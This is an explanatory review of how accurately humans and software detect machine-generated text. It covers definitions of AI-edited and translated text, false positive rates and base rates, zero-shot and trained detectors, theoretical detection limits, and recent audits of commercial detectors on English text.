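# How reliably people and software can identify machine-generated text across languages

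## What counts as machine-generated text, and how identification is scored

Identifying machine-generated text means judging, from a piece of writing alone, whether a person or a language model composed it. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can write by choosing one piece after another. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, making such a program available to anyone with a browser. Since then, teachers, journal editors, admissions offices and online platforms have had reason to ask where a text came from. Some rely on their own reading, while others use a detector, which is software that scores how likely a finished text is to be machine-generated. Both methods make mistakes, which may let a cheating student or a propagandist go undetected when a machine text is missed, or can lead to an honest writer losing a grade or a job when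 a human text is wrongly flagged.

Ozaman (2026) points out in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* that almost all the evidence on detectors comes from English and a few other well-resourced languages, although people now use detectors on writing in many more. Error rates in any language also depend on how a study defines "machine-generated", and definitions vary between studies.

### How a language model writes

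A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. Nearly all the probability falls on "Nairobi" after "The capital of Kenya is", but it spreads over many tokens after "The best thing about Nairobi is". The software then picks one token, usually at random but favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A short essay takes several hundred of these steps. Translation and correction work the same way, except that the model starts with the person's own text, which makes wording that preserves it more probable. Unless someone deliberately adds a mark, the finished text contains no record of how it was produced, so a detector has to rely on statistical patterns such as low perplexity, which means that a language model gives the wording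 a high probability.

### Generated, edited, translated and mixed text

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of machine-generated text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) presents several. Crothers and colleagues (2023) include text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a letter corrected by a spelling checker. Wu and colleagues (2025) define it as "cohesive, grammatically sound, and pertinent content" from a model, which, read literally, excludes clumsy or irrelevant output.

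Narrower terms avoid much of this trouble. Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, typically in answer to a short request. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then corrected, polished or rephrased. AI-translated text is text that a person wrote in one language and a model translated into another. Mixed text has some passages from a person and some from a model, as when someone writes an opening and a model continues it. Ozaman's Kazakh test collection labels polished, translated and mixed passages separately, so that verdicts on them are not counted as verdicts on machine-generated text.

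Some texts are still hard to classify as human or machine-written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes documents in which every token has one identifiable author from documents in which editing has entangled human and machine authorship. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph and replaces every word, the ideas and their order are still the person's, so the individual words don't show who wrote it. Entangled texts are common. The paper cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text.

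*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) tested whether AI editing changes style in the same way as AI generation but to a lesser degree, which would let a detector measure the amount of editing. The study used about 45,000 human and machine-generated English texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Machine-generated texts combined a more varied vocabulary (about two standard deviations above the human average) with a more even spread of word use (about one standard deviation above). Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied, and it made the spread of word use less even rather than more. The study's style features separated edited text from generated text much better than from unedited human writing. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore behave unpredictably on edited text.

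### From a writing history to a label

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) defines Z as the complete history of how a document came about, X as the finished text, and Y as the label "AI" or "human". Whoever builds a test collection applies some rule g to assign the labels, so that Y = g(Z). The detector must estimate Y from X alone. Even a detector that does this very well can be useless to a teacher or editor if g has little to do with the question they want answered.

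In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) make such rules concrete. They recorded 99 people writing more than 350 texts, most of them with a model's help, and logged where every token came from. Under one family of rules, a document counts as AI text if the model's share of its tokens reaches a cut-off. If a person wrote 300 tokens of an essay and a model wrote 100, the model's share is 25%, so the same essay is AI text with a cut-off of 20% and human text with a cut-off of 50%. Dycke and colleagues found that many studies never state the cut-off.

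Such a count can mislead when a student writes an essay in Swahili and has a model translate it into English. The model chose every English word, so its share is 100%, but the student chose the argument, the examples, the order and the content of each sentence. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish who wrote the words from who had the ideas, and they built a detector for the ideas by training it on outlines instead of prose. When models wrote English documents from full outlines of human-written ones, the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged 92% and IdeaLens flagged 7%. The experiment did not test translated student essays, but a translation keeps more of the writer's choices than an outline does, and a detector that responds to wording cannot measure those choices. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) provides more direct but older evidence.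 The tools of that year were 96% accurate on human-written documents, and accuracy fell by 20% when people had written in another language and software had translated the text into English.

Regulators have changed their position on the same case. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way but exempts routine editing. A draft of the official guidance counted AI translation as a substantive change that needed marking, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was published on 20 July. It exempts translation, as it does spellchecking, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). An examiner in English composition could still reasonably treat translation as a substantive change, because the exam tests the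 English wording. Labelling an essay "AI-translated" therefore doesn't settle whether the translation was allowed.

Detectors often flag human writing after a model has only corrected its grammar, though few people would say that a corrected draft has stopped being the writer's own. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ran twelve detectors on 14,700 samples with varying amounts of AI polish and found that they frequently flagged even minimally polished text. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model had made minor corrections. The problem also occurs in Arabic. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, acting as the detector, correctly classified 99.2% of untouched human articles as human, but 87% after another model had polished about a quarter of the text.

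By contrast, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram called only 3.1% of AI-polished peer reviews "AI". The texts, the prompts and possibly the detector versions differ, but some of the gap may come from how verdicts were counted. The peer-review figure leaves out Pangram's middle verdict, for partly AI text, whereas Rajendhran and colleagues merged three verdicts into two. Counting also mattered in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), where the detector GPTZero rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT, but its rate of false flags rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were both counted as AI use. The public demonstration of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, takes the lenient approach of grouping AI-polished text with human text.

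Whether a flag on a lightly edited text is correct depends on the institution's rules about AI use. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model rework published abstracts, with instructions closer to light rewriting than to grammar correction, and ran detectors on the results. A flag on one of these abstracts is correct if the institution bans all use of AI, but a wrongful accusation if it permits language help. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes that writers disclose separately what they used AI for and who directed the work. It argues that no single scale can cover correction, translation, drafting and help with ideas.

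Someone who reads a lot of chatbot prose can pick up some of its wording. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that find words typical of language models turning up in people's speech as well as their writing. If such a person writes an essay unaided, flagging it is an error under every rule based on the text's history. Dycke and colleagues describe another family of rules, which compare a passage with a reference body of human writing. These rules test whether the essay resembles human text, not whether a human produced it, so the same essay could fail. Accusations of misconduct concern what somebody did, so only the text's history matters for them, but a detector can measure only resemblance.

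### Thresholds and error rates

To measure errors, a tester needs texts of known origin. Machine-generated text is easy to produce. For human text, most researchers use writing that predates ChatGPT, but this writing can still be poor. Ozaman, a native speaker of Kazakh, reread 52 human passages from the finished collection and judged only 33 sound. Of the other 19, twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation.

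A detector gives each text a score, *s*. Someone must then pick a threshold, the score above which the output counts as the verdict "machine-generated". Write τ for the threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the standard measures in these terms:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts wrongly labelled machine-generated: Pr(*s* ≥ τ | human).
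- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-generated texts correctly labelled: Pr(*s* ≥ τ | machine). The remainder, 1 − TPR, are misses.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. No threshold enters into it.

Raising the threshold never increases the FPR or the TPR, so reducing false accusations this way usually means missing more machine-generated text. Human readers also have an FPR and a TPR, even when they answer only yes or no, so their performance can be compared with a detector's.

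Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most quoted measure and the least informative. It combines two kinds of error, mislabeling human texts and missing machine texts. On a test with equal numbers of each, a detector that mislabels no human texts but misses 30% of machine texts is 85% accurate, and so is one that catches every machine text but mislabels 30% of human texts. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of machine texts. If 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a program that labels every essay human is 95% accurate.

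### What a flag is worth

A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that the flag is right. Neither the FPR nor the TPR gives the answer, because each describes texts whose origin is already known. The missing quantity is the base rate, the share of machine-generated texts among all those being checked. Writing *b* for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of flags that are right = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR).

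If 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with a TPR of 90% flags 45 of them. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 10 of the 950 human-written essays, so 83% of the essays it flags are machine-written. With an FPR of 25%, it flags about 238 human-written essays, and only 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written. The table also shows results for the same detector in a class where half the essays are machine-written.

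| Machine-written essays in 1,000 | FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 45 | about 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 25% | 45 | about 238 | 16% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 25% | 450 | 125 | 78% |

An FPR of 25% does occur in practice. Fakespot, a public detector trained on English, flagged 25.5% of Ozaman's human-written Kazakh passages. It also caught far fewer than 90% of the machine-generated ones, so Ozaman calculates that if 5% of passages were machine-generated, 93% of those Fakespot flagged would be human-written.

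The base rate alone can do as much harm. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. If 1% of essays are machine-written, about 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% if half are machine-written. Teachers seldom know the base rate, which is one reason to distrust a result such as "98% AI-generated". As Schnell explains, the number may be a rescaled model score, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or something else. It can be the probability that a model wrote the essay only if someone has assumed a base rate, and that rate may be very different from the one in the classroom.

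### Good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every human text a score between 0.6 and 0.8 and every machine text a score above 0.9 has a perfect AUROC of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, a common default, the same detector flags every human text as machine-generated.

Ozaman trained two classifiers on Kazakh text. Both reached an AUROC of 0.998, but at the default threshold of 0.5 they wrongly flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the classifier that had flagged 7.6% flagged 24.4%. This seems partly due to the training data, where machine texts tended to be shorter than human ones, so shortness counted as a sign of machine authorship.

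Calibration remedies this by setting the threshold on known human texts so that the FPR stays at a chosen level (Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap). This requires no machine texts, because the FPR depends only on the scores of human texts. To calibrate to 1%, one scores a collection of human texts and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. Rajendhran and colleagues used some 80,000 human documents. Ozaman had 391, and with a sample that small the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Calibration still cut false flags on 50-word excerpts from 24.4% to 1.0%, but the stricter threshold made the classifier miss more machine text. It caught only 47% and 63% of the passages from two Kazakh-built models that were absent from its training data.

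A threshold that suits one kind of writing may not suit another. Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each of six genres, and for Pangram it ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Part of that spread is probably harmless, because Pangram tends to give scores very near 0 or 1, and when few texts score in between, many thresholds work about equally well. But a calibrated FPR is reliable only for writing like the texts used to set it, and an average can hide large differences between groups of writers. Suppose 50 of the 950 honest writers in the worked example are second-language writers, people writing in a language they learned after their first. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of them and 0.5% of the other 900, it makes between nine and ten false accusations. The overall FPR is the 1% that the calibration aimed for,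 but more than half of the false accusations fall on the second-language writers, who make up about a twentieth of the group.

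## How detectors turn a text into a score

Calibration can help only if the scores already separate human from machine text. Detectors produce these scores in one of two ways. A zero-shot detector runs the text through an ordinary language model and calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the text, without training on labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to many texts labelled "human" or "machine".

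### Perplexity

A language model can also score a text that already exists, because at each position it gives some probability to the token the writer used. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) ).

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. This means that predicting each token was about as hard, on average, as guessing among 2.8 equally likely options. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, the average is 2.60 and the perplexity is about 13.5.

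The simplest zero-shot detector flags texts with low perplexity, because generation software tends to pick likely tokens and people often don't. Checkers seldom have access to the model that may have written the text, so they have to measure perplexity with a different one. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tried this in Czech with a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B. Converted to perplexities, their averages were about 27 for texts from the Czech National Corpus and 8.5 for GPT-4o counterparts. A threshold of 15 would separate those two groups quite well, but it would also flag the typical human-written Wikipedia article, at about 11, and the typical thesis abstract from before ChatGPT, at about 10.

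Wikipedia probably has low perplexity because so much of it was in the model's training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an extreme case, where a model trained on many copies of the text can predict every word. A limited vocabulary also lowers perplexity, which is why second-language writers come up so often in arguments about detectors.

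Detectors also mistake machine text for human writing because they don't have access to the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unsurprising given that request, but without it they make the perplexity so high that the paragraph looks human.

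### Rank, curvature and the two-model ratio

Later zero-shot methods compare each word with the alternatives at that point in the text. A token with a probability of 0.05 may be the most likely option after "The best thing about Nairobi is", but after "The capital of Kenya is" it would rank far below "Nairobi". *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) therefore uses each word's rank in the model's predictions. It colours a word green if it is among the 10 most likely, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Words outside the top 100 were about 2.4 times as frequent in human texts as in machine texts. In a small test with 50 articles from each of six sources, a classifier using these rank groups reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one using average probability. The colours also raised the accuracy of 35 students from 54% to 72%, though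 the machine texts came from models available in 2019.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared a whole passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps, and it does this about a hundred times. The suspected source model computes the probability of the original and of every copy, and the score is

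log p(original) − average log p(altered copies).

If the model generated the passage, most changes make it less probable under the model, while changes to a human passage can move the probability either way. Mitchell and colleagues call this property curvature, because machine text sits near a peak in the model's probabilities and human text usually doesn't. On fake news generated by GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

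A hundred rewrites per text take a lot of computing. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the rewriting and compared each token with others the model could have put in its place. Suppose the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Words drawn at random with these probabilities have an average log-probability of −0.80. The first word's log-probability is 0.45 above that average, and the third's is 1.50 below it. The detector adds up these differences over the text and divides by the standard deviation expected from random draws. Machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. The new method took four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

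Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, deals with the capybara problem by using two closely related models. It first computes the log-perplexity of the text under one of them. It then measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each position, whatever word the writer actually used. The average of this second quantity is the log cross-perplexity, an estimate of how surprising a machine's continuation of the same text would be. The score is

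log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity,

and here a low score means "machine". A strange topic raises both numbers, so their ratio changes less than either does. The capybara paragraph had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its ratio was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars labelled it correctly.

### How these methods are used now

By late 2026, GLTR, DetectGPT and their successors are mostly of historical interest or used as baselines. *SPADE* (2026) runs Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with newer pairs of models as baselines for its own detector, and *SnapJudge* also uses both as baselines. Other papers adapt the old scores. *VietBinoculars* (2025) applies the two-model ratio to Vietnamese, and *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) builds on the curvature score and uses a statistical theorem to choose its threshold.

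Much of the early testing was also easier than real use. Researchers often gave a model the first 30 tokens of a human article and let it continue, whereas people give chatbots instructions. For *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Wang, Rushing and colleagues put the same kind of openings inside instructions and hid the instructions from the detectors. Across seven collections of English text and five recent models, the average AUROC was 0.59 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.60 for Binoculars. Both methods compare the surprise of the actual text with the cross-perplexity, Fast-DetectGPT by subtracting and Binoculars by dividing. Instructions lowered the cross-perplexity but left the surprise of the text almost unchanged, which moved the scores of machine texts into the human range. Wang and colleagues scored the texts with a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and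 other choices might have given better results.

Average entropy, a much older measure, did better in the same test, reaching an AUROC of 0.81 on its own. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions at each position, and it is low when one token has nearly all the probability. In earlier experiments by Bao and colleagues, on continuations by five older models, its AUROC averaged 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The usefulness of a signal can evidently change with the generation of models and the way they are prompted.

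Wang and colleagues improved on entropy by measuring how sharply it rises and falls within a text, relative to its average. Machine text had sharper peaks, and the new score reached an average AUROC of 0.87. On biomedical answers the AUROC was only 0.56, apparently because human writing full of technical terms has similar peaks. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, and surprise varied more in the human ones. The findings are compatible because entropy measures how open the choice of the next word is, while surprise measures how unlikely the chosen word was. A model may still choose a likely word when many are possible. The explanations are harder to reconcile. Both papers use a psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly, but Wang and colleagues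 argue that people follow it more closely than models do, and Basani and Chen argue that models follow it too closely. Even if the measurements hold up, neither explanation is secure enough to predict what the next generation of models will do.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from examples how machine text differs from human text. The company Pangram says its detector first splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists into one for the whole text, and a final layer, the classifier head, converts that list into a prediction, where 0 means human and 1 means machine. During training, software compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

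Many developers take an encoder, a model that has already learned to fill in missing words, and train it further on labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. Few start with an untrained network. Multilingual encoders such as XLM-R have learned from many languages, so a detector fine-tuned in some languages can work in others. Al Ali and colleagues cite a study in which detectors trained on English, Spanish and Russian news worked fairly well on Czech news.

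The choice of training examples affects what a network learns to detect. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the machine texts were essays, a network could score perfectly by recognising reviews. Emi and Spero avoid this by pairing each human document with a machine-generated one, which they call a synthetic mirror. They might ask a model to write a title for a human essay, then ask it for an essay with that title. The two texts share a subject and a genre, so the network has to find differences in the writing.

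Most pairs soon become too easy to teach the network anything, and Emi and Spero found that adding more random examples stopped improving accuracy. They had a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Their method for using it, known as hard negative mining, has four steps:

1. Train a first version of the detector on a modest set of pairs.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags.
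3. Generate a mirror for each of these documents and add both texts to the training set.
4. Train the detector again, and repeat.

Each round concentrates on the human writing most likely to cause a false accusation, so the method lowers the FPR directly, but it can only correct mistakes on the kinds of writing in the pool. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of training, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron. After they added Enron emails to the training set, it made no errors on 1,000 others they had held back. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) later applied the same idea to misses by searching for the machine texts with the largest errors and adding them to the training set, along with their human counterparts.

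Detectors also make new mistakes when new language models appear. In 2026 Pangram told its users that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and it released a retrained version, Pangram 3.3. A test result for a trained detector therefore applies only to the version tested and the language models that existed at the time.

It is often hard to find out what the network has learned. A Czech encoder fine-tuned by Al Ali and colleagues correctly labelled 71.6% of essays by Czech schoolchildren. Many of those essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that stops a line from breaking between two words. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, accuracy fell to 42.4%. The character appeared nowhere in the training data, so the network may have learned to treat anything unusual as a sign of a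 human writer.

These detectors mostly measure something other than perplexity. Among Czech texts of the same origin, Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations, at most 0.2 in absolute value, between log-perplexity and the scores of their own detectors or of the commercial detector Plagramme. Some learned cues may be as simple as words that AI overuses. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. Their 14 measures of style don't capture such words, but a detector that takes the raw text as input can use them.

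A trained detector can also estimate how much a model contributed to a text. EditLens, for example, gives each text a score and classifies scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as machine-generated. The detector described in *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses technology from EditLens.

### Sentence structure without words

Some detectors ignore vocabulary. Ahmed and Hammond (2026), in *Dependency AI*, run each text through a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of every word. "Amina wrote the letter" becomes "subject, main verb, determiner, object". They then train a classifier only on how often each label and each pair of neighbouring labels occurs.

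On a mixed test in Chinese, English, German, Italian and Russian, this grammar-based classifier reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a fine-tuned XLM-R, although XLM-R was better in Chinese and Italian. Its accuracy using grammar alone suggests that replacing a few typical chatbot words would not make a text look human to every detector. But the grammatical patterns depend on genre. In a harder task, the classifier had to identify whether a person or one of six models had written a text. Its accuracy was 89% when the training data covered every genre, but 29% on scientific abstracts when the training data contained none. Part of the English signal came from a label that the parser gives to relations it cannot identify, so the classifier may partly be detecting the parser's failures. Many low-resource languages have no good parser.

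### The impossibility bound

No detector can separate texts that people and models are equally likely to write. Asked for the capital of Kenya, both may answer "Nairobi", and the word doesn't show which of them wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a general limit on detection from this kind of overlap, which they measured using total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a model would. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every text and 1 if no text could come from both sources.

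Take any set of texts that a detector might flag. The model's chance of producing a text in that set can exceed the human chance by at most TV, so TPR ≤ FPR + TV at every threshold. Since the TPR also cannot exceed 1, the area under the best possible curve of TPR against FPR gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The table also gives the highest possible TPR for a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

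| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine texts is 0.5, a detector can still have a respectable AUROC, but it would miss about half the machine texts at a low false positive rate. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the same limit as the lowest possible error rate when human and machine texts are equally common, which is (1 − TV)/2, or 40% when TV is 0.2. The limit also applies to human readers, because the proof covers any way of sorting texts by their wording.

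The bound is undisputed, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test, since nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so they ran two indirect tests. In the first, larger networks came closer to matching an artificial language whose probabilities were known exactly. In the second, they merged GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups of tokens and compared the order of the groups in human and machine text. The difference was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2. But merging tokens hides most differences in word choice, so this result is weak evidence about the true TV, and all the GPT-2 models date from 2019.

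*Uncertainty in Authorship* argues that detection is temporary because the goal of training is to imitate human text. That describes the first stage of training fairly well, but developers then train chatbots to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which can make their style less like ordinary human writing. Mitchell and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, after DetectGPT worked well even on the largest public models they tried.

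### How longer texts and more samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that TV depends on how much text the detector analyzes. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of machine-written sentences and 40% of human ones. For a single sentence, TV on this feature is 0.2, and flagging every sentence that has it gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. With 25 independent sentences from one source, flagging the source when most of them have the feature gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15%. With 101 sentences, the rates are about 98% and 2%.

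Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two distributions differ at all. If a single sample has a TV of δ, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

If the distance is halved, a detector thus needs about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, a simple word-count classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

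The basic proof assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a style, so each adds less information than an unrelated sentence would. A second theorem shows that this dependence increases the amount of text needed. The samples must also have the same origin, so the proof does not cover a text written partly by a person and partly by a machine. An automated social media account with hundreds of posts fits these conditions well. A teacher with one suspicious essay usually cannot meet them, because the student may have written the other essays unaided, and those would not show who wrote this one.

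### What the bound means for current models

The theorem limits the detection of a particular model only once the TV is known, but it can also be used in reverse, to work out a minimum TV from a detector's results. A detector's TPR minus its FPR can never exceed TV, so a large difference between the two rates proves that TV is large. Hans and colleagues caught more than 90% of ChatGPT texts in their main tests while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones, which means TV was at least about 0.9 for those texts. Poor results prove much less. Binoculars reached an AUROC of 0.60 in tests by Wang and colleagues, which implies only that TV was at least 0.1. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 0.87 on the same texts, which raises that minimum to about 0.5.

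These minimums hold only for the texts tested. TV between AI and human writing differs between a one-line answer and a long essay, and between one group of writers and another. A model that imitates a particular person may be close to that person's writing and far from everyone else's. The bound also allows better detection with a watermark, which raises TV by deliberately changing the model's word choices.

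## How accurate detectors are on English text

The best commercial detectors rarely flag human-written English, at least when the text is a few hundred words long and was written before ChatGPT. They also catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a simple request. Free detectors do much worse, and even a commercial detector can miss most of a new language model's output.

### Two tests of commercial detectors

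Jabarian and Imas ran four detectors on 1,992 English passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. The detectors were three commercial products (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free classifier, built on the encoder RoBERTa, that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 output.

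The commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.4% of the human passages, depending on the genre, and Pangram never flagged more than 0.75%. The RoBERTa classifier wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%. A better threshold would not have made it accurate, because its AUROC was close to 0.5 in many genres and below that in some.

The results for commercial detectors somewhat overstate how accurate they would be in practice. Jabarian and Imas tailored the threshold for each genre to the texts they were testing, which a teacher or editor can't do without already knowing which texts are machine-written. With a single threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates (FPRs) stayed low, but Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most about 4% in any genre with the tailored thresholds. It was excellent at ranking machine-written texts above human ones, but it gave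 many machine-written novel excerpts low scores, so the best threshold for novels was 0.003. Novel excerpts also made up half the collection, so any overall rate mostly describes performance on old novels.

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary use, taking each detector's verdict at its default setting. The human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, with five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. No errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.6%, and possibly more, because five passages by one author are less informative than five by different authors.

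Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 texts from short requests, such as one for a story about a lost dog. No detector missed more than two of them. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

Originality.ai's results differed sharply between the two tests. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.1% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages and missed a great deal of machine text. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged 4% of human passages and missed one in 297 plain machine texts. The detector versions, language models and human samples all differed, so the cause is uncertain, but lowering the threshold would also make a detector flag more human text and miss less machine text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that Originality.ai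 leans towards calling text machine-generated.

### Audits since August 2026

In the largest recent audit, the preprint *Frontier models need only one text* (1 December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English human-written documents, and it flagged none. It caught 97% of the fully machine-generated texts in their wider collection. One of the researchers works at Pangram, and the team left out human documents whose origin they doubted, such as machine-translated web spam. Most of their sources are public, so the detectors may have trained on some of the same texts.

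University admissions essays are much less likely to be in anyone's training data. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested detectors on essays of 250 to 500 words from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT came into use. Counting only clear "AI" verdicts, the FPR was at most 0.1% for Pangram and 0.3% for GPTZero. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, averaging 0.3% for Pangram and 0.8% for GPTZero. When Pangram's "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI, its share rose to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

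Two studies of scientific abstracts found almost no false flags. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one.

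| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram FPR | GPTZero FPR | Originality.ai FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by well-known authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Admissions essays | Essays from 2020 to 2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
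| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts from 2009 to 2018 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents of several kinds | 0% | not tested | not tested |

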